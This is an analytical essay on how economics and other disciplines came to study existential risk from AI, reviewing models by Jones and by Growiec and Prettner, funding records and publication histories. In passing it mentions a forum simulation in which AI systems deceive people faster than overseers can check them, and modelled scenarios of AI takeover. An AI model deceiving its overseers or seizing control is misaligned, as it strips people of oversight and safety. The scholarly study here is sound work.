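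Leading journals published work of this kind, including two of the five that matter most to economists' careers. The *American Economic Review* published a paper on averting catastrophes by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck in 2015, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published "Life and Growth" by Charles Jones, a Stanford specialist in economic growth, in 2016. Jones argued that as people get richer, it may be best to slow growth to save lives, because life becomes more valuable relative to extra goods. Economists therefore had the methods and outlets to study AI risk, but few did.

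Economists mostly asked what AI would do to productivity and jobs, which they had data on. In the usual model of automation, machines take over some tasks and people move to others, so growth rises a little and people stay in control. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and an economist who expects effects that small has little reason to ask whether AI could kill everyone.

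### Early exceptions

Robin Hanson, the economist who replied to Chalmers, had been modelling machine intelligence since the 1990s. In "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", a manuscript that circulated from 2001, machines at first make human workers more productive, so wages rise. Once machines can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers, while the economy grows at least ten times faster than before. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a single machine could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, in one of the most detailed exchanges between an economist and a writer on AI risk.

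William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, asked in a 2015 working paper (published in a journal in 2021) whether computing was about to make economic growth accelerate without limit. That would require information to replace ordinary labour and capital easily enough, so he looked for signs of such replacement in economic statistics. He concluded that this "singularity" was not near. He tested for faster growth and did not estimate any danger.

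In 2019 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation whose working papers most economists follow, published *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, which Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek wrote for a later volume, describes the 2019 book as dealing primarily with narrow AI, which does specific tasks. But the 2019 book also included a comment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who thought computers would eventually do almost everything people can. Charles Jones, who came to AI risk through growth theory, contributed a chapter with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones on what would happen if AI automated research itself. In some versions of their model, growth becomes infinite within a finite time.

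### Cowen asks for a model

In 2023 Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast EconTalk that nobody had produced a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. He said he had asked many well-informed people, and that after twenty years of discussion "there isn't a single model done". He pointed out that climate and Covid researchers had models that outsiders could inspect and test against data. People worried about AI instead wrote long online essays, which he thought piled up arguments and raised anxiety.

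The forum thread *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* drew several replies. One reader had built a small simulation in which alignment improved at first, then collapsed once AI systems became better at deceiving people than people were at overseeing them. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported that both agreed it was cool but not evidence. Another mentioned Carlsmith's report, which multiplies the probabilities of successive steps towards disaster, but doubted that Cowen would like it. A third thought the exercise was a mistake because "mathematization of (almost) nothing is even worse than nothing".

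In related discussions, others listed models of parts of the process, such as forecasts of when computers will be powerful enough to match people. One commenter compared the problem to nuclear war. Physicists can model a warhead, but analysts do not dismiss the danger just because nobody has an equation for whether a government will use one. This is a good answer to the demand for one complete model, but it does not excuse the lack of models for the parts that mathematics can handle. Models let readers see which assumption produces the disaster.

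Cowen also wanted people who worried about AI to submit their work to journals. He raised this again in 2025, after a critic found errors in the model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. Referees might have caught those errors before publication.

Jones was already working on a model. He presented it on May 26, 2023, at Markus' Academy (2023), an online lecture series at Princeton. In it, he takes the probability of extinction as given and works out what people should do about it, which is not quite what Cowen had asked for.

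### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) begins with a technology that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can use it for as long as they like and then stop. To decide when to stop, they need to compare extra consumption with lost lives, which Jones does using the value of a year of life. In the United States, that value is about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption of about $40,000.

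Using the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance of losing a year of life worth six times consumption, an expected loss of 6%. Continuing is therefore worthwhile at first. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. Once it is worth ten times as much, the expected loss equals the gain and people should stop.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

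| γ | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, the best policy is to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption, about three times the growth in American output per person since 1870. When γ is 2, people should stop once consumption has risen by 57%, because life has then become too valuable to keep risking. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 12%, more than the 10% gain, so people should never start, whatever γ is. Jones made up both risk figures as illustrations, yet whether to start depends on which one is used.

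In a second model, people take the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, first if the AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and then if it immediately makes consumption infinite. He repeats both calculations for an AI that also halves the yearly death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
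|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption adds little to well-being. In Jones's calibration, a person's well-being is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is 6 today and would rise to 7 with infinite consumption. Someone choosing between 6 for ever and a gamble on 7 should accept a risk of at most 1 in 7, or 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7%.

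Longer lives do not lose value in this way. Extinction takes away years of life, so that loss can be compared directly with a gain of a hundred years. The effect is even stronger for someone who cares a great deal about future generations, because every later generation would also live longer. If Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption and longer lives rises above 90%.

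That last result depends on an assumption many people would reject. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity would be a loss beyond the individual deaths should accept less risk than Jones's tables allow. Jones acknowledges this, and also that his model leaves out the option of waiting. If ten years of research could halve the risk, people might do better to delay an AI that already passes his test.

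*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such models assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and leave out its incentives to harm or help them. Incentives are a natural subject for economists, and including them leads back towards the kind of model Cowen wanted.

The final version appeared as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a prominent journal for short papers. The journal is a sister publication of the *American Economic Review* but is not itself one of the top five economics journals. Earlier that year, it had published a paper by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports that their paper showed society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain. That review of the field cites six works on how advanced AI might change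 growth or work, but it cites only the papers by Jones and by Acemoglu and Lensman for models that include risk.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that people would build advanced AI anyway and asked how much they should spend to make it safer. When American agencies judge safety rules, they value preventing a death at about $10 million. This figure is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

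On the same terms, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per American (about $85,000). Jones spread the payment over 10 to 20 years, which came to about 5% to 10% of income a year, before allowing for the possibility that money might not remove all of the risk. He noted that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. His 1% was cautious compared with the medians of 5% and 10% he quoted from Grace's survey of AI researchers.

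The full model also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years, that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. It gives no weight to future generations. With these inputs, the March 2025 draft recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

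These recommendations do not fit Jones's initial calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income, or $134,000 per person. Lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The same mismatch appears whichever input he changes. The last two columns of the table use his value of a life, 180 years of average consumption, and his model treats consumption as equal to income.

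| Input changed | Recommended spending, share of GDP a year | Cost over ten years, in years of income | Value of the risk removed, in years of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
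| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The draft appears to mix its units, measuring the value of a life in years of consumption but counting ten years of sacrifice as one. If the cost covers all ten years, optimal spending in the same model is zero for a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP a year for a 5% risk, and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Jones's conclusion therefore still follows from the survey medians, but not from his own cautious figure of 1%.

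The most important input is how much safety spending reduces the risk, and there is hardly any evidence about it. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. That is worth paying if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. Under Jones's assumption about effectiveness, it would lower the chance by less than half that much. But he assumed that each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. The first few billion dollars may do far more good than later ones if researchers begin with the easiest problems.

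Jones's broader claim, that the world spends too little on reducing AI risk, needs much weaker assumptions. One estimate put spending on catastrophic AI risk at about $50 million in 2020. If a life is valued at $10 million, the American figure, spending a thousand times as much, $50 billion, would pay for itself by preventing 5,000 expected deaths. Among eight billion people, this means lowering the chance of extinction by less than one in a million. If a life is valued at a tenth as much, the required reduction is still less than one in 100,000.

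### The Economics of p(doom)

Jakub Growiec, of the Warsaw School of Economics, and Klaus Prettner, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, took a bleaker view. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the path to disaster into four uncertain steps. Transformative AI, which they define as machines able to do every economically valuable task better than people, may arrive (p₁). It may then take over the important decisions (p₂). Its goals may be misaligned from the start (p₃), or they may be good at first but impossible to correct when something goes wrong later (p₄). The probability of doom is

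p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each probability is 50%, the total is about 19%.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, growth can't explode unless AI takes over, because slow human decisions would hold everything else back. An imaginary planner acting for humanity therefore has to choose between safe growth of 1.75% a year and much faster growth with a chance of extinction. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and growth after a takeover is 30% a year. The planner would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, the planner would accept the takeover only if extinction came at least 196 years later. With a γ of 1, the acceptable immediate risk rises to 45%.

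Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with a γ of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year forever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". They doubt that real decisions will follow the planner's advice, because a few political leaders and company heads will make them, and the careers of such people suggest an unusual appetite for risk.

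According to Growiec, audiences at conferences and seminars received an earlier draft of the paper well, but seven journals desk-rejected it. One of them, *Futures*, replied that the topic was outside its scope, though it describes itself as interdisciplinary and devoted to the study of futures. An eighth submission went to referees, who recommended rejection.

Growiec reports three main complaints from the referees. They called the probabilities subjective and lacking in empirical support. One referee found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility too abstract, with no practical way to implement them, and thought it too absolute to assume that an AI takeover could never be reversed. Growiec replied that nobody can measure the probability of extinction from past cases, because that would require past extinctions, and that the argument does not rely on any particular probability. He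 added that nobody has solved alignment, so no paper could explain how to implement it.

His answer about probabilities is right for the 0.28% figure, which the model calculates without any estimate of the actual risk. It is weaker for the conclusion that the world spends too little, which requires some idea of how large the danger is and how much spending can reduce it. The 2026 version shows how easily the probabilities can mislead. Growiec and Prettner write that even on Yann LeCun's very low estimates, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year. But they calculate that payment by assuming that a takeover has happened, in which case the chance of doom is about 2%. LeCun's estimate was below 0.01%, some 200 times lower, and they match it only by making a takeover very unlikely.

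The demand for practical definitions seems unreasonable, since economists model inventions without explaining how to build them. The complaint about irreversibility is correct but makes little difference. If people could recover from half of misaligned takeovers, the planner would tolerate a 0.56% risk of misalignment instead of 0.28%.

A stronger objection is that the model leaves people little room to become better off. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple, C, of the bare minimum for survival. When γ is 1.5, well-being is 2(1 − 1/√C), so it can never exceed 2. Their tables fit a present value for C of about 47,000, as if someone had measured American consumption in dollars and set the minimum at one dollar a year. People today would then already have 99.5% of the well-being that any amount of consumption could bring, so the planner refuses almost any gamble to gain the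 rest.

The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. The table shows how lowering C alone changes the planner's limit.

| Consumption today, as a multiple of the survival minimum | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | 430 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 18 | 6% |
| 16 | 6 | 16% |

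With Jones's value for a year of life, the limit is therefore closer to 16% than to 0.28%. The willingness to pay changes much less. If γ is 1 and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the planner would still give up about 80% of consumption to remove a 10% risk, mainly because survivors in the model enjoy growth of 30% a year forever.

### What the rejections show about economics journals

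According to Growiec's publication list, the paper appeared in 2026 in *Economic Modelling*, an established specialist journal. The April 2026 version thanks two anonymous reviewers, the editor, Jones and several other economists. It also thanks Poland's National Science Centre, an ordinary public funder, for a grant to study whether advanced AI will bring "Extinction or Cornucopia". The argument changed somewhat before publication, since an online summary of an earlier version, *The Economics of p(doom)*, describes the choices of a representative individual, whereas in the final version a planner acts for everyone.

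One paper's history can't show that journals are closed to the topic. Economists commonly submit a paper to several journals in turn, and the editors who desk-rejected this one may have had reasons other than its topic. Growiec had also published on the subject before, in a less prominent journal, *Technological and Economic Development of Economy*. That paper, *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024), discussed how to estimate risks that have never materialised and whether spending on them is fair to people who are poor today. Another researcher who read Growiec's account replied that about ten papers on transformative AI had passed peer review, after many rejections.

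Growiec thinks the problem is partly one of method. Journals prefer studies based on data, but by the time researchers have data on one AI system, companies have released better ones. He also wrote in a forum comment that "Reviewers hate unfamiliar setups" and that editors prefer to play safe, so modest changes to familiar models are much easier to publish. Jones's experience is consistent with this, since he used the standard tools of growth theory and the value of life and was already well known for both. His success shows that a prominent economist could publish on extinction in a leading journal, but a junior economist might have fared differently.

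Economic theory may also explain why economists have neglected AI risk. Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. If humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction each year, there is a 39% chance that nobody will be alive in fifty years to benefit from an investment made today. A rational person will therefore invest less in the distant future, including in its safety.

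### Assuming the technology exists

In September 2025 the NBER held a conference at Stanford on the economics of transformative AI. Its organisers told participants to "suspend disbelief" and assume that such technology exists. Their example was Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems that match the brightest people in nearly every field and work 10 to 100 times faster. Economists often reason from assumptions they do not fully believe, so the instruction let them study advanced AI without first arguing about whether it would come. Authors who submit such papers to ordinary journals still have to persuade editors that the assumption is worth making.

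The resulting volume has sixteen papers. As Agrawal and colleagues describe them, most concern innovation, competition, work and the spread of information. Some reach alarming conclusions. In one model, wages fall towards the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero. In another, AI makes central planning more efficient than markets, so whoever controls the AI could control the economy. Only one of the sixteen subjects, how much to invest in AI safety, is directly about catastrophe, and Jones had already taken it up.

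Work on the economics of AI risk has continued to grow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be, cites a recent NBER working paper, "The AGI Race and Existential Risk". Other new work, such as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), deals with how to share income if machines do most of the work.

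On May 21, 2026, Andrew Leigh, an Australian government minister and former economics professor, gave a public lecture at the University of Tasmania. The local branch of the Economic Society of Australia helped organise it. The text, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), opens under the heading "The last externality". An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in a decision, such as smoke from a factory. Jones had already written that the actions of AI laboratories have huge externalities, since a company that gambles with everyone's lives bears only a tiny part of the possible loss. Leigh had written a book about extinction five years earlier, so the lecture is better evidence of his own interests than of his profession's, but it does show that a professional society was willing to give the subject a platform.

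A statement about AI that more than 200 economists signed in July 2026 is a better guide to what many economists would support in public. It names job displacement as a danger but not extinction. The signatories may have kept to the danger on which economists have the most evidence and authority, and an economist who worries about both could readily sign it. The computer scientists' open letter of 2015 also left out extinction.

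## How funding, publishing, hiring and AI progress affected uptake

By 2016, a leading computer science conference had published a paper on aligning machines with people, about eight years before leading philosophy or economics journals published an article on AI risk. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, appeared at NeurIPS that year. It describes a game in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows, so the robot has to learn it from the person's actions. The table compares the earliest clear examples in each discipline.

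| | Philosophy | Computer science | Law | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First notable paper | 2003, Bostrom | 1965, Good | 2010, McGinnis | 2023, Jones |
| First organised programme | 2005, Future of Humanity Institute | 2008, AAAI panel; 2015, first large round of grants | 2020, Legal Priorities Project | 2025, NBER conference |
| First article in a leading venue | 2024, *Philosophical Studies* | 2016, NeurIPS | 2025, *Fordham Law Review* | 2024, *American Economic Review: Insights* |
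| First regular hiring | Many posts in AI, none known for AI risk | 2016, company safety teams | A few appointments | None known |
| Main funder | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy and AI companies | Private donors | Universities and public research funders |

Several entries are judgement calls. Economics would start in 2001 if Hanson's paper on machine intelligence counted, but the manuscript is about growth and wages, not the dangers of AI. The Future of Humanity Institute studied many subjects besides AI.

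An early first paper on AI risk did not lead to early acceptance in a field's leading venues. The gap between the first paper and the first article in a leading venue was 51 years in computer science (from Good's article to the NeurIPS paper), 21 in philosophy, 15 in law and one in economics. The first papers are spread over six decades, but the first articles in leading venues all appeared within ten years. Something must have changed in that decade, and funding is an obvious candidate.

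### The funding record

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI did almost all the work on risks from superintelligence and together spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Spending across the field rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. These figures are rough, because they leave out ordinary computer science that might prove useful for safety and assume that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year.

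Much of the growth in 2016 came from one round of grants. After the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* reports that it received nearly 300 proposals and chose 37 teams to share about $7 million. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy says it added $1,186,000 because it considered this the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety and thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover.

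The largest award listed in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, $1.5 million, went to a new centre under Bostrom at Oxford. Four grants for conferences and education totalled about $449,000. The remaining 32 projects, most of them in computer science, shared about $5 million. Michael Webb of Stanford received money to study the economic effects of AI, and Peter Asaro to study legal liability for what machines do. The list also includes AI Impacts, which later surveyed AI researchers about the risk.

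The shares by discipline depend on how one classifies the Oxford centre. It belonged to an institute in the philosophy faculty, and counting it as philosophy would give that discipline about 21% of the money. But the centre studied strategy and policy, so very little went to philosophical research. No funder appears to publish totals by discipline, and anyone compiling them would have to settle many similar cases.

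About eighteen months into the projects, the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought the programme had made safety research look more legitimate, but it could not tell by how much. It had also become more worried that some researchers were describing work they would have done anyway as safety research. Many of the projects had only around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost, so they had little room to start anything new.

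Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, soon became the largest funder. In 2016 it gave the University of California, Berkeley, about $5.6 million to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and in 2019 it gave Georgetown $55 million to start CSET, the source of many of the publication counts described earlier. It also gave Stanford $100,000 for research on the security of machine learning, partly because it expected such funding to move the field in a good direction. A later grant of $2,587,634 paid for computing power for safety research at Berkeley. That was nearly twice the grant that funded the philosophy fellowship and two other activities. The University of Chicago received $244,728 for a fellowship programme on existential risk.

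The FTX Future Fund was a second very large donor for a few months. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By September it had committed about $160 million to several causes, including AI. Its staff resigned on November 10, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. FTX's lawyers later sought information about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, which ran the philosophy fellowship and hosted the first law workshop.

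Public money came later. In early 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of computing research in American universities, opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and that October it awarded $10.9 million. Open Philanthropy paid part of the cost, so the programme is weaker evidence than it seems that the field had become settled and routinely funded. An earlier NSF call for proposals also drew on the movement. An NSF official had contacted Russell, partly because of the 2015 open letter, and Russell argued for including wording similar to the Future of Life Institute's.

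Governments elsewhere have since started programmes. The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for work on AI systems whose safety people can check mathematically. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from public bodies, charities and companies including Anthropic. The project invites proposals in economic theory and game theory as well as computer science, so economists can now apply for government money to work on alignment.

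Private giving has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* compares Coefficient with other donors, using best guesses for those that publish no figures. Its 2025 total for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it counts grants differently.

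| Funder | Given in 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Five smaller funds | about 19 | about 30 |
| Coefficient's share of the total | 72% | 56% |

Some of these sums overlap, because funders give to one another's programmes. Little of the money seems to go to philosophy, law or economics. LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025, about 1.5% of what Coefficient committed to AI that year. Among the open calls of 2026, one of the better fits for a legal scholar was Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), which offered around $10 million for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI.

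### Testing the money explanation

If outside money caused uptake, articles in leading venues should appear a few years after the first large grants, and disciplines without donors should publish little. Law fits this pattern well, since donors funded the Legal Priorities Project from 2020 and people associated with it published in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. Computer science fits less well, because the NeurIPS paper appeared only about a year after the Future of Life Institute chose its grantees. Most of the projects had begun only in September 2015, so some researchers must already have been working on the problem.

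Funding and publication did not always go together. In economics, Jones published on extinction in a prominent journal although his discipline had no large programme on the subject. In philosophy, donors supported the Future of Humanity Institute for almost twenty years before a leading journal printed much on AI risk. That money gave researchers time to think and write books, and nobody had made journal articles a condition of it. When the Center for AI Safety paid philosophers to write papers, a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* followed within about two years. Money therefore seems to have sped up publication in philosophy mainly when funders asked for publications.

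The collapse of the Future Fund, a large donor, does not clearly show whether money was the main cause of work on AI risk. If it was, the work should have slowed, but it kept growing, and Azmi and colleagues' yearly count of documents more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. However, Open Philanthropy could replace part of the lost money, and some grantees had already received theirs. A bigger problem is that OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the new interest would make any loss of work caused by the missing money hard to detect.

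### Publication rules and hiring

Publication rules do not by themselves explain the order in which the four fields took up AI risk. If they did, computer science and law would both have moved before philosophy and economics. Computer science, with its quick conferences, did move first. But law, which allows simultaneous submissions and had perhaps the easiest route into print, was among the last to have a leading article on the subject.

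Fast publication did little to increase uptake in law because few law professors were writing about AI risk. Publication rules probably affect how long a finished paper waits to appear, but Jones had a much easier time getting published than Growiec and Prettner did under the same rules.

If hiring incentives affected uptake, established professors should have taken up AI risk first, because young scholars had reason to avoid a topic that no department hired for. Younger scholars should have followed when jobs appeared. Chalmers, Russell, McGinnis and Jones all had secure posts when they wrote about AI's future. In computer science, jobs and papers appeared at the same time. AI Impacts estimated that at the end of 2016 Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just joined, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each.

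Philosophy job advertisements fit the hiring explanation less well. Demand for philosophers of AI was already growing in the 2010s, but the leading journals still printed little about catastrophe, presumably because those jobs did not require work on risk. Some young people also did not wait for jobs. Winter and Martínez, for example, started a research group in law before any law school was advertising for the subject. Donations soon paid the group's staff, so the group is also evidence that funding mattered.

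### The ChatGPT shock

The remaining explanation is that scholars took AI risk seriously when they could see AI improving. If so, each discipline should have taken up the subject soon after its members could see progress. Computer scientists saw it first, when neural networks began to improve quickly in 2012, and the discipline's grants, workshops and first leading papers on AI risk followed in 2015 and 2016. Most philosophers, lawyers and economists had no reason to follow research on Atari games, but they could see progress for themselves by using ChatGPT.

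The release of ChatGPT reached all four disciplines on the same day, so it is the closest thing to an experiment in this history. Economics reacted most clearly. Jones presented the discipline's first notable paper on the risk, a model of growth and extinction, in May 2023, six months after the release. The first law workshop on the risk followed in August. In computer science, respondents to Grace's surveys forecast much earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022.

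Visible AI progress explains philosophy's interest less well. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and Chalmers wrote in 2010, both before the rapid progress in neural networks. Even the 2023 fellowship was probably not a response to ChatGPT. The grant that paid for it also supported prizes at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, which opened two days before ChatGPT's release, so the funder had almost certainly made its plans already. The Legal Priorities Project also began before ChatGPT. Arguments such as Good's persuaded the people who took up AI risk early. Visible progress better explains why ordinary members of their disciplines followed.

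Differences in publishing speed also exaggerate the differences in how disciplines reacted to the same event. Suppose one scholar in each discipline started writing on the day ChatGPT appeared and finished six months later. The computer scientist and the economist could post their papers in June 2023. The law professor could submit in August and appear in print in 2024. If the philosopher waited a year for acceptance, the article would appear in mid-2024 or later. The gap between 2024 and 2025 in the comparison table is therefore almost no evidence of which discipline reacted first. But delays of this size cannot explain computer science's eight-year lead.

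A better test would count papers by the month in which authors first submitted or circulated them, from 2020 to 2024. A jump in all four disciplines in early 2023 would be good evidence that ChatGPT mattered. ChatGPT's effect would still be hard to separate from the effects of other events that year, such as the release of GPT-4 in March and the one-sentence statement on extinction in May.

### Four cases are too few

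With only four disciplines to compare, an explanation can fit by luck. Suppose two disciplines took up a question early and two late, and an irrelevant factor is present in two of the four. There are six possible pairs, so the factor has a 1 in 6 chance of matching the early disciplines exactly. With four independent factors of this kind, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%.

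The disciplines also influenced one another. The Center for AI Safety supported philosophers and lawyers in the same year, Goldstein wrote in both philosophy and law, and Jones took his estimates of risk from a survey of computer scientists. If economists took up AI risk partly because computer scientists had already made the subject respectable, the two disciplines are not independent cases of uptake.

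Funders follow interest as well as create it. Musk explained his 2015 donation by pointing to the open letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said, and he agreed with them. By his account, the signatures led to the donation, but the signatures came out of a conference organised by people who already wanted such research. Open Philanthropy contributed after seeing the proposals. According to its own review, about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. Some of those might still have received money if other grants had been cut.

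The effects of funding and AI progress have since become even harder to separate, because progress now makes the donors richer. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Only part of that would go to AI safety. Anthropic had gone public by late November, when Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen to the field if AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. A breakthrough that alarms scholars may now also raise the value of the shares that fund their grants, so future growth in the field will be poor evidence that either funding or AI progress alone caused it.

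### A theory of intellectual movements

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, try to explain why some new research programmes succeed by comparing them to political movements. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as an organised, collective effort to pursue a programme that other members of the field find contentious. Such a movement is political because it would change who gets jobs, money and attention. They make four general claims about when these movements emerge and succeed, which Muehlhauser (2014) sets out in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, before an interview with Frickel.

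One theory is that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status members of a field are unhappy with its main tendencies. In philosophy, Chalmers complained that academics had neglected the singularity, and in computer science, Russell warned that his field was pursuing intelligence without enough thought about control. In law, Posner complained that the profession was doing little about catastrophes, but this led to no movement on AI, and the people who eventually started one were early in their careers. In economics, Jones was able to publish on extinction without attacking his discipline.

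They also expect movements to do better when they have resources such as jobs, funding and prestige. The cases of philosophy, computer science and law all support this to some degree. But the claim is hard to refute, because prestige counts as a resource and successful movements nearly always have some. Even economics could be counted as support, since Jones had a chair at Stanford.

According to the theory, movements also need places where members can have sustained contact with possible recruits, a factor that explanations based on money and hiring miss. Philosophers met future colleagues in a shared Oxford kitchen, law students met theirs in a group at Harvard, and computer scientists met theirs at workshops beside the large conferences. Economists interested in AI risk had fewer such places of their own before the 2025 NBER conference, and they produced scattered papers instead of an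 organised group. However, a growing group also organises more meetings, so the contact may be partly a result of success.

The last claim is that members must present their ideas in ways that matter to people already in the field. This fits every discipline. "Concrete Problems" used a cleaning robot as its example instead of a superintelligence, Thornley used theorems about preferences, Arbel and colleagues described alignment as a principal-agent problem, and Jones used the value of a year of life. *New academic fields as social movements*, which applies a similar theory to the rise of strategic management, likewise argues that a new field earns legitimacy partly by following the norms of its established neighbours. But Growiec and Prettner also used a familiar framing, a standard economic planner, and were repeatedly rejected. Familiar framing is easy to find in papers that succeeded,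 but a fair test would also count how often it appears in papers that failed.

The theory mostly leaves out changes in the thing being studied. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he thought it largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science. He said that champions of winning ideas build networks and alliances to support them. This describes well how lawyers and philosophers organised, but it does not explain why so many people who had belonged to no network became interested within months of using a chatbot.

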